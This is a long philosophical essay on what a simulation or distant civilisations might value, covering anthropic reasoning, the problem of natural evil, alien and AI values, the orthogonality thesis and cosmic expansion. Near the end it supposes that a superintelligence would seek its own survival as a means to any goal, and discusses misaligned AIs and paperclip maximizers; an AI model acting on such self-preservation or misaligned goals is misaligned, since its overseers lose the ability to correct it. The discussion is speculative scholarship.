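Suppose someone starts out 99% confident that they are unsimulated and that nobody will run simulations. The other 1% is their credence that they are unsimulated but their descendants will make a billion simulated people for each unsimulated one. Thomas would keep the ratio between these two possibilities at 99 to 1 and add the matching cases in which the person is simulated, which outweigh the rest by about ten million to one. Carlsmith points out that the person could instead move almost all of the 1% to being simulated and leave the 99% unchanged.

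Both adjustments are consistent, but both have strange results. Under Thomas's adjustment, a small chance of future simulations makes us almost certain that we are simulated. Under Carlsmith's alternative, if we are not simulated, the chance that our descendants will make so many simulations falls from 1% to about one in a hundred billion, even though we have learned nothing about our descendants. Carlsmith is unsure how we should adjust our credences overall.

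The choice also affects what we should think about simulators' motives. In the example with historians and entertainers, Thomas's method implies that if our descendants' counterparts simulate us, they are about 47% likely to be historians. If we instead move each group's original share to being simulated, that probability is about 90%, as in the original forecast, where nine of the ten cases with simulations had historians.

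### A reason not to simulate

Thomas doubts that seeing our descendants run simulations would make it more likely that we are simulated. If people in base reality made 100 simulated worlds, and each of those contained 100 more in which nobody ran simulations, 99% of all worlds would contain no simulations. Finding some in our own world could therefore be evidence that we are unsimulated.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris argues that advanced civilisations that care about their survival are unlikely to run simulations with conscious inhabitants, because of the computing power that simulations within simulations would need. All the simulations ultimately depend on computers in base reality, whose capacity is finite. A civilisation that may itself be simulated therefore takes a risk by starting one. It could overload the computers that its own world runs on, or the people who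 run its world could shut it down to prevent this. Even a small simulation might be dangerous, because its inhabitants might create others. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with recognising this risk.

This argument depends less than the others on what we find in our own world. Harris says that if we discovered how to run simulations with much less computing power, we still couldn't be sure that running them that way was safe, because the discovery might not apply to the computers outside. But the argument does depend on advanced civilisations acting prudently, and humans have been reckless about climate change and nuclear weapons. Harris blames this recklessness mainly on ignorance and the difficulty of acting together, and adds that a civilisation's long survival is some evidence that it responds to danger. The first part of this reply relies on human behaviour, so it may not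 hold outside our world.

Harris presents this as a reason to doubt that we are simulated, but it also bears on what our simulators would be like if we are. Suppose 90% of advanced civilisations are cautious, and 1% of the cautious ones run simulations, compared with 50% of the others. About 85% of the civilisations that run simulations are then incautious, although only 10% of all civilisations are. This inference covers simulators in general, because it applies to inventors as much as to copyists. If our descendants turned out to be cautious, they would be a poor guide to the typical simulator.

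But civilisations might run simulations despite the danger for different reasons. Some might care little about their own survival, while others might not have noticed the risk or might be convinced that they live in base reality. If the ten civilisations in the example run simulations only because they are convinced of this, they could value their own survival as much as the other 90 do.

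## What the features of our world suggest about possible simulators

If we are simulated, and we set aside doubts about whether evidence from inside a simulation can tell us about the world outside it, we could try to infer what our simulators want from what they have put in our world. A feature of our world favours one kind of simulator over another only if it is more common in worlds made by the first kind, as in the earlier example of an uneventful life.

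This example uses three kinds of simulator that seem equally likely at first. Historians re-create the past as it was, benefactors want to give people good lives, and testers want to see how a society copes with trouble. For each kind, the table gives a made-up probability that its worlds contain severe suffering, as ours does.

| Simulator | Starting probability | Chance of severe suffering | Probability after seeing suffering | The same, under SIA, if benefactors run 100 times as many worlds |
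|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Benefactors | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Testers | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

If all three kinds of simulator run equally many worlds, the suffering in ours makes historians the most likely and nearly rules out benefactors. The last column supposes that only one kind exists, we don't know which, and benefactors would run 100 times as many worlds as either of the others. SIA then makes benefactors by far the most likely, even though only one in twenty of their worlds turns out badly. In the same way, a safe airline with enough flights can have more crashes than a dangerous one. Benefactors become more likely than historians once they run more than 18 times as many worlds, but nobody has observed how many worlds any simulator runs. Under SSA, with all simulated people in the reference class, the probability of benefactors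 would stay at 0.03, because it depends only on the share of people who live in worlds like ours.

The result also depends on how precisely we describe the suffering. In *Natural evil*, Dainton cites an estimate that cancer kills about 80,000 children a year, and notes that elephants have twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene while humans have one. A benefactor who designed our genome could presumably have given us twenty as well. If benefactors allowed suffering of this kind in only one world in 1,000, and the other two chances stayed the same, the probability of benefactors in the last column would fall from 0.78 to 0.07.

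### Suffering and the simulators' morals

Philosophers of religion have long argued about what suffering shows about God. The problem of natural evil is to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful creator would make a world with earthquakes and childhood diseases, which no human chose. *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (Johnson, 2012) describes it as a conflict between three claims: God exists, God designed the universe and its laws, and natural disasters are a by-product of those laws. Johnson argues that nobody has reconciled them. His *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011) concludes that theists who insist they know God exists must accept that somebody else designed our universe and that it is most likely a computer simulation.

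Johnson thinks theists will find this unpalatable, but Dainton defends it as a serious solution. He compares the amount of disease in our world to the amount of violence in the Grand Theft Auto video games, because in both cases the designers chose it. Theists often say that God allows murder because he values free will, and on this view they could say the same about earthquakes. Facal (2024) says in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* that the philosopher Dustin Crummett calls this a "subsumption theodicy", a defence of God that treats apparently natural evils as the result of wrongdoing by created beings.

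On Crummett's description, then, our simulators have done something wrong. Johnson's conclusion requires only that they be imperfect. Dainton suggests that they might make worlds for research, amusement or art, and adds that a researcher may have to build a world and watch it to learn how it will turn out. He also wonders whether our world is an experiment to find out how a world like it could contain less natural evil. Such simulators would be testers with a benefactor's aims, so the suffering in their worlds would not show that they were indifferent to it.

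Someone who believes in kind simulators can also borrow excuses that theists have made for God. One, which the philosopher Richard Swinburne defends, is that disasters give us opportunities for courage and compassion. Johnson replies that if a film villain caused disasters with a giant laser for that reason, we would lock him up as insane. Another excuse is that the simulators have good reasons that we can't understand. Johnson answers that suffering still lowers the probability of a good creator, even if such reasons are possible. In the example with equally many worlds, someone persuaded by this excuse might raise the chance of severe suffering under benefactors from 0.05 to 0.3. The probability of benefactors would then be 0.18, still well below the initial 1/3. The chance of severe suffering under benefactors would have to reach 0.7 before suffering stopped being evidence against them.

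The suffering might also be fake, an excuse that is more plausible for simulators than for God. Bostrom mentioned in 2003 that our memories of pain could be false, though he admitted that nobody can take this seriously while in pain. Facal adds that it is hard to see why simulators would give us false memories of pain.

Dainton thinks that anyone certain that God exists should be almost certain, given natural evil, that we are simulated, even if our descendants are unlikely to run many simulations. Facal concludes from the same suffering that we are probably not simulated. He assumes that simulators would have nearly unlimited power and knowledge within their simulation, and argues that they would probably also be good, so they would not fill a world with pointless suffering. He thinks only a cooperative civilisation could build a simulation on this scale, and that cooperative species learn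 to treat their partners well and gradually extend this to outsiders. As evidence, he cites the abolition of slavery and torture, the spread of votes for women and the decline of violence.

If Facal is right, suffering should also worsen our opinion of any simulators we have. Suppose someone is 50% confident of being simulated, and thinks a simulator is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be indifferent. Suppose also that severe suffering has a 5% probability in a good simulator's world, and a 90% probability in an indifferent simulator's world or an unsimulated one. After taking suffering into account, this person should be only 13% confident of being simulated. But the probability that their simulator is indifferent, if they have one, rises from 10% to 67%.

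Facal considers how good civilisations might still produce a world like ours. They might have set it running and left it alone, a single malicious person might have made it, or the simulators might need what they learn from it, perhaps to prevent a pandemic. He replies that good simulators would build in automatic stops, that one person would probably lack the resources, and that simulators could get their knowledge from beings who don't feel pain. He also argues that each explanation adds details to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable.

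These replies concern what most advanced civilisations would do, but the simulators of harsh worlds may not be typical. Similarly, a small minority of incautious civilisations could run most simulations. Even if Facal's evidence about moral progress is sound, it could tell us little about the civilisations that make harsh worlds.

Bostrom suggested another reason for simulators to behave well. Since they may be simulated too, they can't rule out that their own simulators will reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards. Even people in base reality can't be sure they aren't simulated, so everyone has some reason to behave ethically, and knowing that others have this reason strengthens it.

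But this gives simulators a reason to be kind only if they think their own simulators value kindness. Those who suspect that historians are simulating them might try to be accurate instead. The suggestion also may not help us tell different kinds of simulator apart. If fear of judgement halved the chance of severe suffering under every kind of simulator, our suffering would be stronger evidence that we are unsimulated, but the relative probabilities of historians, benefactors and testers would not change.

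### Guessing at purposes

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson guesses why our descendants would simulate us by looking at why people run simulations today. Some would do it to study history, but he thinks perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be for storytelling and entertainment. For example, someone might want to play a famous actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. That simulation might last one night, contain only the people in the building and a few visible from it, and end early if that person got bored.

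Hanson concludes that if you might be simulated, you should live more for today, be entertaining, try to take part in pivotal events and keep the famous people around you happy, since a simulator may be playing one of them. He adds that if simulators like to play God and judge people, you should live a life they would praise, though he doubts that anyone who plays God would put much emphasis on humility. In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson (2001), Hal Finney counted 21 uses of "if" in the essay and objected that such speculation depends heavily on the simulators' motives.

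Hanson bases his list of expected purposes on present habits and doesn't test it against what our world contains. Testing it would mean asking which purposes make lives like ours common. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, expects simulations run for intense experience to contain more intense lives than simulations run for scientific or historical discovery. If he is right, a dull afternoon is evidence that any simulation we are in is run for discovery rather than intense experience.

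How strongly a dull evening counts against simulators who want entertainment depends on which simulated people are conscious. Hanson's simulated party has one visitor and perhaps fifty guests who are there to fill the room. If all of them are conscious, most are having an ordinary evening, so a dull evening may be weaker evidence against entertainment. But Hanson also says that simulators might use very simple programs for background people, who would mumble like extras in a film. If only the visitor and a few interesting guests are conscious, a dull evening is stronger evidence against entertainment.

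### Living at a special time

Hanson also thought that simulators might be especially interested in pivotal people and events. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* applies this idea to people who work on or think about advanced AI. The post imagines someone among the first thousand people to try to influence the creation of superintelligent AI, which it predicts will be the most important event in history. Since at least 100 billion people have lived, the chance that a randomly chosen person would be among that thousand is at most one in 100 million. But a superintelligence that wanted to know what other AIs exist might simulate those people in particular many times, because their choices affect what kind of AI gets built. Someone in that position should therefore become much more confident of being simulated.

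Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, go further and propose that the simulator is probably a "paperclip maximizer", a standard example of a superintelligence whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare. In their hypothesis, it simulates many biological species up to the point where they create superintelligence, to learn what rivals it may meet as it expands through space. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, they call the timing of our existence "suspiciously convenient". They also think their hypothesis fits the amount of suffering in our world, since such a machine would be indifferent to it, and the lack of a satisfying plot in our history, which someone running the simulation for entertainment might have provided.

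Many other purposes would explain the same timing. A historian might want to know how a civilisation came to build machines more capable than itself, and an entertainer might want the drama. Elsewhere in the mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Robert Bradbury suggested that simulators might study how many ways civilisations can "crash and burn" when technological change runs out of control, how often they reach that point, or what leads some of them to give up the technology.

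Living close to the arrival of advanced AI can be strong evidence that there are simulators but only weak evidence about what they find interesting. Suppose that simulators are equally likely to be historians, entertainers or rival-mappers, and that each type simulates the same number of people. Suppose also that 50% of the people simulated by historians live at such a time, compared with 40% for entertainers and 80% for rival-mappers. A simulated person who lives then should raise their credence that their simulator is a rival-mapper only from 33% to 47%. If the same person began with 10% credence that they were simulated, and one unsimulated person in a thousand lives at such a time, their credence in being simulated should rise to about 98%.

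Even the 98% depends on whether we chose the feature fairly. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* admits that everyone has something exceptional about them by chance. One commenter compares the argument to a man named Alex being surprised that his name is Alex, and adds that people in many fields think they are influencing the most important event in history. The post's author answers that someone looking at the world from outside would notice influence over the most consequential event, but not a name. This is a good answer if creating superintelligence really is that event, but the people in the other fields believe the same about theirs.

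Our world's detail may be evidence that we are not in a simulation run to find out what kind of AI humans would build. A commenter on *Our Reality* points out that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, so such a simulator could leave out butterflies and perhaps consciousness too. Another replies that our world may only seem detailed, as a dream does.

Miller and Turchin offer many other observations in support of their hypothesis, but several overlap. They list separately that superintelligence seems near, that they and their readers are unusually interested in it, and that computing has recently advanced very quickly. If these three observations were independent and each favoured rival-mappers by two to one, their combined weight would be eight to one. If all three simply result from living now, it would be little more than two to one. Miller and Turchin also count both the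 complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physical laws in their favour, though they admit that the second point counts against the first.

Miller and Turchin's argument depends heavily on the number of simulations. They say we are most likely to be in a simulation run by whoever creates many, and that a paperclip maximizer with thousands of galaxies' worth of resources could create a great many. We haven't observed that number, and the argument for putting benefactors ahead of historians relied on the same kind of unobserved number. They accept that they could be wrong if other simulators create huge numbers of people like us for different reasons.

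Even if we knew that our simulator was mapping its rivals, we would not know its values. Another commenter on *Our Reality* points out that a superintelligence aligned with its makers would also want to know which other superintelligences it might meet. It could limit the suffering in its simulations by faking most of it. Knowledge of possible rivals helps with defence and trade, so it would be useful to a simulator that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips and to one that wanted to protect everyone in it.

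## Evidence about values from human beings, evolution and AI development

Studying how values arise on Earth is probably the best way to learn what other agents want. Natural selection gave humans their first values, culture changed them, and AI systems may come to hold values of their own. If the same processes operate elsewhere, they may often produce similar values. We can't look for signs of most distant civilisations' purposes in our world, because those civilisations, if they exist, had no part in making it. Studying our own case works only if our history and physics are real, or a reasonably accurate copy of something real.

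### Two routes to distant values

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) wants people to help distant agents who reason as they do, so he has to ask what those agents want. He argues we can get "at least weak evidence" about this and describes two ways to look for it.

One approach is to treat human beings as a sample of the agents whose values we want to know. The most relevant humans would be those who accept Oesterheld's argument for cooperation, but they are very few, and accidents in how the idea spread may have made them unusual. Oesterheld compares them to the computer users of 1970, whose technical skills set them apart from the general population. He therefore looks at human values in general as well. Even these could mislead us, because most of the agents might be AIs, software copies of brains, or evolved creatures very different from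 us.

The other way is to model the processes that produce values, including biological evolution, cultural evolution and the passage from biological minds to AI. Since almost every agent in the universe either evolved or descends from agents that did, we would need no sample if we had a good enough model. But nobody has such a model, so Oesterheld suggests combining the two approaches. We could start with something humans value and ask whether evolution would favour it in other species. He warns against "just-so stories", in which people invent an evolutionary reason why some human custom had to arise.

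A wish to retaliate helps an animal only if it lives among others and can remember which of them wronged it. We might therefore expect something like resentment in most intelligent social species, but not in solitary ones. This kind of reasoning is less useful for predicting what a value will be about. Many species might respect authority, but each would respect its own authorities. Oesterheld is sure that extraterrestrials care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States.

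He also distinguishes near values, which concern things close to us in space and time, from far values, which concern distant things. For example, someone might want cannabis to be legal but dislike their daughter smoking it. Only far values matter for his purposes, because distant agents care about how we treat our friends only as something that happens far away from them.

Psychologists have found that people think about distant things more abstractly and pay more attention to their central features. Oesterheld expects the same of other civilisations, because making specialised tools and forming large societies require abstract thought. He cites a study by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legalising marijuana or slowing climate change. Only the expectation that a change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted support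 for it.

If this holds for other species, many distant agents care whether we are kind. Oesterheld treats the result as tentative. The participants may have valued kindness only as a sign of welfare, findings in social psychology often fail to replicate, and a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would disagree about what counts as moral behaviour. His argument also gives more reason to expect that other species think abstractly than that abstract thought would lead them to the same values.

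### Two maps of values

How much we can learn from human values depends on how values are distributed among civilisations. Oesterheld draws two imaginary maps, which he says have no factual basis. On one, the values that agents actually hold form small clusters separated by wide empty spaces. On the other, they fill a single compact region, more densely in some parts than in others.

On the clustered map, a slightly wrong guess describes values that nobody holds, while on the compact map it describes the values of somebody nearby. This makes the clustered map discouraging if values are also fragile, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom, and so fills the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks human values are less fragile than Yudkowsky suggests, and says a world of repetitive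 happiness would still be much better than a world of suffering.

He also has a reason to expect some of the gaps to be filled. Few people on Earth combine the morality of the Bible with that of the Quran, but this is partly an accident of history. In a large enough universe, there are worlds whose Bible requires people to fast during Ramadan. This is a good reason to expect many variations on human values, but it doesn't show that a species descended from solitary hunters would have values even roughly similar to ours.

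### How much one civilisation shows

Suppose that some unknown share of civilisations values fairness, and that every share from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The expected share is then 1/2. If we now find that our own civilisation values fairness, high shares become more probable, because we were four times as likely to find this if the share is 80% as if it is 20%. The new expected share is

∫θ² dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

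where θ is the share and both integrals run from 0 to 1. There is still a 25% chance that fewer than half of all civilisations value fairness.

The size of the change depends on the prior. Statisticians often use a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose average is a/(a + b), to describe beliefs about an unknown share. Finding one example raises the average to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

| Starting belief about the share | Distribution | Expected share before | Expected share after |
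|---|---|---|---|
| Every share is equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 2/3, or 0.67 |
| It is probably near one half | Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 11/21, or 0.52 |
| It is probably near 0 or near 100% | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 11/12, or 0.92 |
| It is probably very small | Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 2/101, or 0.02 |

Someone who started with the uniform prior and examined 18 civilisations, nine with the value and nine without, would arrive at Beta(10, 10). Nobody has examined any, so anyone who starts with Beta(10, 10) needs another reason for it. The last row suits a very specific value, such as the wish to fast in a particular month. The human example doubles the expected share of such a value from 1% to 2%.

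All four rows describe someone who doesn't yet know what humans value. No human is in that position, and we can easily decide that a value must be common throughout the universe just because it seems natural to us.

The roughly eight billion people on Earth share ancestors, a planet and much of their history, so they aren't independent draws from the universe's population. If they were, and all of them valued fairness, the uniform prior would put the expected share of that population that values fairness within about one eight-billionth of 100%. But once we know that a few thousand people value fairness, asking the rest tells us more about humans and almost nothing about anyone else, just as inspecting every bee in one hive tells us very little about how hives differ. Two human cultures that developed separately are better evidence than two neighbours, because a value they share probably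 doesn't depend on the details of either culture, though it may still depend on human biology.

This reasoning is largely ordinary statistics. A biologist who found one fish in an unexplored lake could make the same calculation about the lake's other fish. The anthropic part is the assumption that our civilisation is a fair draw, which is doubtful if the value affects how many people a civilisation contains. If civilisations that value fairness have ten times the population of the others, a randomly chosen person probably lives in one even when such civilisations are fairly rare, so under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, the expected share rises only from 0.50 to 0.56. Under SIA, if the number of civilisations doesn't depend on the share, the number of people who find what we found is proportional to the share, so the expected share still rises to 0.67.

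The choice of reference class matters here too. If the class contains only people who wonder about alien values, they can't learn anything about other civilisations from finding that their own is curious, because everyone in the class would find the same. Similarly, a telephone survey can't show how many people own telephones, because it only reaches people who have one.

### Reasons to expect agreement

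Our own values are much better evidence of what others value if nearly all civilisations agree. Bostrom suggests several ways this could happen in his draft on the cosmic host, though only as possibilities. The host's members may have developed under similar influences and so acquired mostly compatible preferences. Some thinkers have held that all sufficiently enlightened individuals come to want the same things.

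Bostrom also suggests that social change may have a few stable end points. Societies that have AI advisers and can redesign their members might move towards shared values, wherever they started. He doesn't think humanity's continuing disagreements are strong evidence against this, because future technology will change the conditions so much. But this also makes the idea hard to test, because if convergence begins only after a society can redesign its members, we can learn little about where it ends from present human values.

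His most unusual suggestion is that failures of AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, may nearly all lead to the same kind of goals, in every civilisation. An AI could end up with any of countless unintended goals, but we understand too little about how such failures happen to rule this out. If he is right, the values of many distant agents might depend more on how minds learn than on which species built them.

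In a comment on Jim Buhler's post *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Will Aldred expects roughly the opposite. He thinks natural selection and culture narrow the range of values that biological civilisations hold, but that the goals of misaligned AIs are probably spread more evenly over all possible goals. AI would then undo part of the narrowing.

Suppose 60 of 100 civilisations value fairness, and misaligned AIs replace half of the 100 regardless of their values. About 30 of the remaining civilisations then value fairness. If the 50 AIs have many different goals, fairness is still far more common than any one of those goals. If the AIs all have the same goal, that goal is more common than fairness, even though no biological civilisation ever wanted it.

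Bostrom points out that if failed attempts at alignment all lead to one goal, and most members of the host are AIs with that goal, the host might prefer that our attempt fail too. If failures instead lead to several competing, resource-hungry goals, the host might prefer that we succeed. His guess about what the host wants from us therefore depends on whether failures in machine learning converge on one goal, which nobody knows.

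### Intelligence and goals

The main argument against expecting agreement is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. So an AI could excel at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

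Bostrom allows for some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a mind could be excellent at planning and lack whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

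Oesterheld, writing about agents who cooperate at a distance, imagines twenty sadists who reason exactly as his argument requires and successfully cooperate to get more hours of torture for everyone in the group. He also observes that Yudkowsky and Tomasik have similar views of decision theory but quite different values. So even if we knew that a distant agent reasoned as we do, we couldn't infer that it shared our aims.

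The thesis is about which goals are possible, but we need to know which are common. Even if a mind could have any goal, some goals could be far more common than others. Bostrom thinks we can predict something about the goals of evolved aliens. He would not be surprised if they cared about food, injury, predators and their young, or if social species resented free riders. He expects AIs to be less predictable, since they need not intrinsically value any of these things.

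He warns that we are poor judges of how much minds can differ. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. We may therefore think that human values vary widely when we have seen only a small part of what is possible.

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they intended. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Whatever its final goal, it will probably want things that are useful for almost any goal, such as its own survival. The first two ways require us to know something about where the AI came from. The third applies to AIs anywhere, but it predicts what they will seek as a means, and an AI that wants to count grains of sand might seek the same things as one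 that wants to help people.

### Which values spread

Some values may come to shape more of the universe because the agents who hold them expand. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that a civilisation with a swarm of solar collectors around its star could send probes to every galaxy it can ever reach, using about six hours of the star's energy or less. This assumes each probe needs to deliver only 30 grams of self-copying machinery. More than two and a half million galaxies were close enough that a civilisation leaving any of them two billion years ago, at half the speed of light, could have reached us by now.

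Since expansion takes so few resources, a single motivated group could undertake it. A civilisation stays at home only if every capable group holds back or is stopped. If each of 100 groups independently had a 1% chance of launching probes, the chance that none did would be 37%. With 1,000 groups, it would be about one in 23,000.

Armstrong and Sandberg list five motives for expansion. Some groups may want to settle other galaxies, and others may want to escape their rulers. The rulers may send out "police probes" to prevent this, even to places they don't want to use. A civilisation might also spread out to survive disasters, or to keep rivals from taking the resources first. Because such different motives can all lead to expansion, we would still know very little about what expanders want in the end if we learned that expansion was common.

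Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a certain speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents new civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their model's three parameters are how often such civilisations appear, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of their appearing rises with time.

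The last of these comes from the idea that life must pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all in a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. If n is 6, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable longer than about 50 billion years.

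They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who sees an empty sky has to appear before then. They treat our date as roughly typical of when grabby civilisations begin, even if our own descendants never become one. Our not seeing any grabby civilisations suggests that these civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, because we would then have little time to notice them before they arrived.

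From these assumptions, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now. The result depends on anthropic assumptions, including that our place and date are typical. Someone who rejects them has less reason to think grabby civilisations exist.

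Quiet civilisations could still be far more numerous than grabby ones. Suppose grabby civilisations start out as quiet ones, and each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Hanson and colleagues find that we can then expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have been active in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. At that ratio, most civilisations would have quiet values, but the few grabby ones would control nearly all the territory.

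Buhler asks which values would be common among expanders. He argues that agents who value expansion for its own sake will tend to gain more territory than those who worry about things like polluting space. This could happen between civilisations or between groups within one. He suggests that the most powerful civilisations may therefore care little about suffering.

He thinks it is trivially true that some values favour expansion more than others, but he is very unsure how much this matters. Carl Shulman has argued that agents who want to fill the universe with happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand, because they could claim the territory first and pursue their real aims later.

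The arithmetic supports Shulman when civilisations start far apart. Suppose a cautious civilisation spends a million years debating whether to expand, then spreads as fast as a reckless one. After a billion years, if nobody has got in its way and we ignore the expansion of space, it holds about 0.3% less volume than the reckless one. A commenter on Buhler's post also notes that if efficient propulsion exists, even slightly expansionist civilisations would spread at nearly the speed of light.

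Competition within a civilisation could matter more because small advantages accumulate. In 1998 Hanson argued that after many generations of colonies, colonists at the frontier would value whatever kept them there. If one set of values gives its holders a 1% advantage in each generation, that advantage compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations. But Armstrong and Sandberg expect probes to go directly to distant galaxies, with as few as two generations between the original civilisation and its last colony, in which case the same advantage would compound to about 2%.

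A civilisation could also fix its values before it expands, perhaps by building an AI that never changes its goals. Buhler accepts that this would leave only competition between civilisations. So the strength of the effect depends on how colonists travel and whether their values can change, and we have no evidence about either.

### Doubts about expansion

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question whether rapid expansion can last. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common. Many solutions assume that a successful civilisation would grow exponentially, as humanity has done. But human populations that grow this way often run out of resources and then slow down or collapse, as probably happened on Easter Island. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have never grown exponentially.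 We may see no aliens because civilisations that grew quickly collapsed and those that grew slowly haven't reached us yet.

If Haqq-Misra and Baum are right, patience and restraint may be more common among surviving civilisations than ambition. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes up their objection that the usual argument generalises from one planet. But the objection also applies to Haqq-Misra and Baum's own examples, since Easter Island and the Kalahari are both on Earth. They say their conclusions are not definitive for much the same reason.

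*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) replies that limits on growth can't resolve the paradox if they affect only some civilisations, and only before they start settling other stars. The reply depends partly on a separate theory about transport between stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument about uniformity leads to a similar objection, because a few exceptions would be enough to fill the sky.

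Observation can't yet settle the matter, because expansion might be hard to see. Suppose there is a 50% chance that expanders have reached our part of the universe. If we would notice them 90% of the time, an empty sky lowers that chance to 9%. If we would notice them 10% of the time, it lowers the chance only to 47%. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand while leaving very weak signs, so the empty sky is evidence against loud civilisations but not against quiet machines. Armstrong and Sandberg also think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

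### What else the cosmic host requires

Even a reliable forecast of alien values would not show that there is a cosmic host whose norms we should follow. That conclusion needs a series of further assumptions, each of which depends on those before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational enough for us to understand them in terms of preferences and decisions.
2. Some of them can coordinate over enormous distances, perhaps without any contact.
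3. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
4. Some of these preferences give us moral or practical reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence that we built could find out what the preferences are.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

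Evolution gives some support to the first assumption, since animals that pursue food and safety badly tend to leave fewer descendants. But an octopus solves problems well without doing anything like decision theory, and intelligent aliens might also live successfully in their surroundings without reasoning in ways we would recognise.

Coordination is harder to infer from anything on Earth. Human norms usually develop among people who can watch, reward and punish one another, whereas a message between galaxies can take millions of years. Civilisations might instead coordinate by predicting each other's choices, but this becomes less reliable the more they differ. If one civilisation were much stronger than the others, the others might obey it, but that would be domination more than a shared norm.

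Expansion may not support the third assumption. An agent that spreads police probes through millions of galaxies behaves as if it cared about all of them, but it might want only to be left alone. Other advanced civilisations might hide, lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, or take no interest in anyone else. Any count of civilisations would include them, but they would have little influence on the host's norms.

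The fourth assumption is partly a matter of moral philosophy. Learning that most civilisations want something doesn't by itself show that we ought to provide it, although we may have practical reasons to do so if they can affect us.

A superintelligence could work out far better than we can which values evolution and AI development tend to produce, but it would still have only one civilisation to check its theories against unless it found another. With the uniform prior, finding a second, independent civilisation that valued fairness would raise the expected share of civilisations that do from 2/3 to 3/4, and finding one that didn't would return it to 1/2.

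## Indifference and imprecise probabilities over values

Someone who starts by treating every share of fair-minded civilisations as equally likely is applying the principle of indifference, which says that we should give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. This works well for a die that looks the same on every side. With simulators' values, the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide simulators into friendly and not friendly, the probability that a simulator is friendly is 1/2. If we divide them into friendly, hostile and unconcerned, it is 1/3. If we then split the unconcerned simulators into those who watch us and those who have forgotten us, it falls to 1/4, even though we have learned nothing new.

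A continuous scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we want the chance that more than half of all simulators are friendly. If every share of friendly simulators from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But we know just as little about the chance that two randomly chosen simulators are both friendly, which is the square of that share. If every value of the square is equally likely, the answer is 3/4, because the share is above 1/2 whenever its square is above 1/4.

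In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that people who adopt indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. We face risk when we know the chances, as with a fair coin, and uncertainty when we don't. Unlike a credence of 1/2 in heads, a credence of 1/2 that the simulator is friendly may reflect only our choice of categories.

### Indifference about where one is

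Weatherson was replying to *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004), which defends a much narrower principle. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so both are reading the message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and so should surrender.

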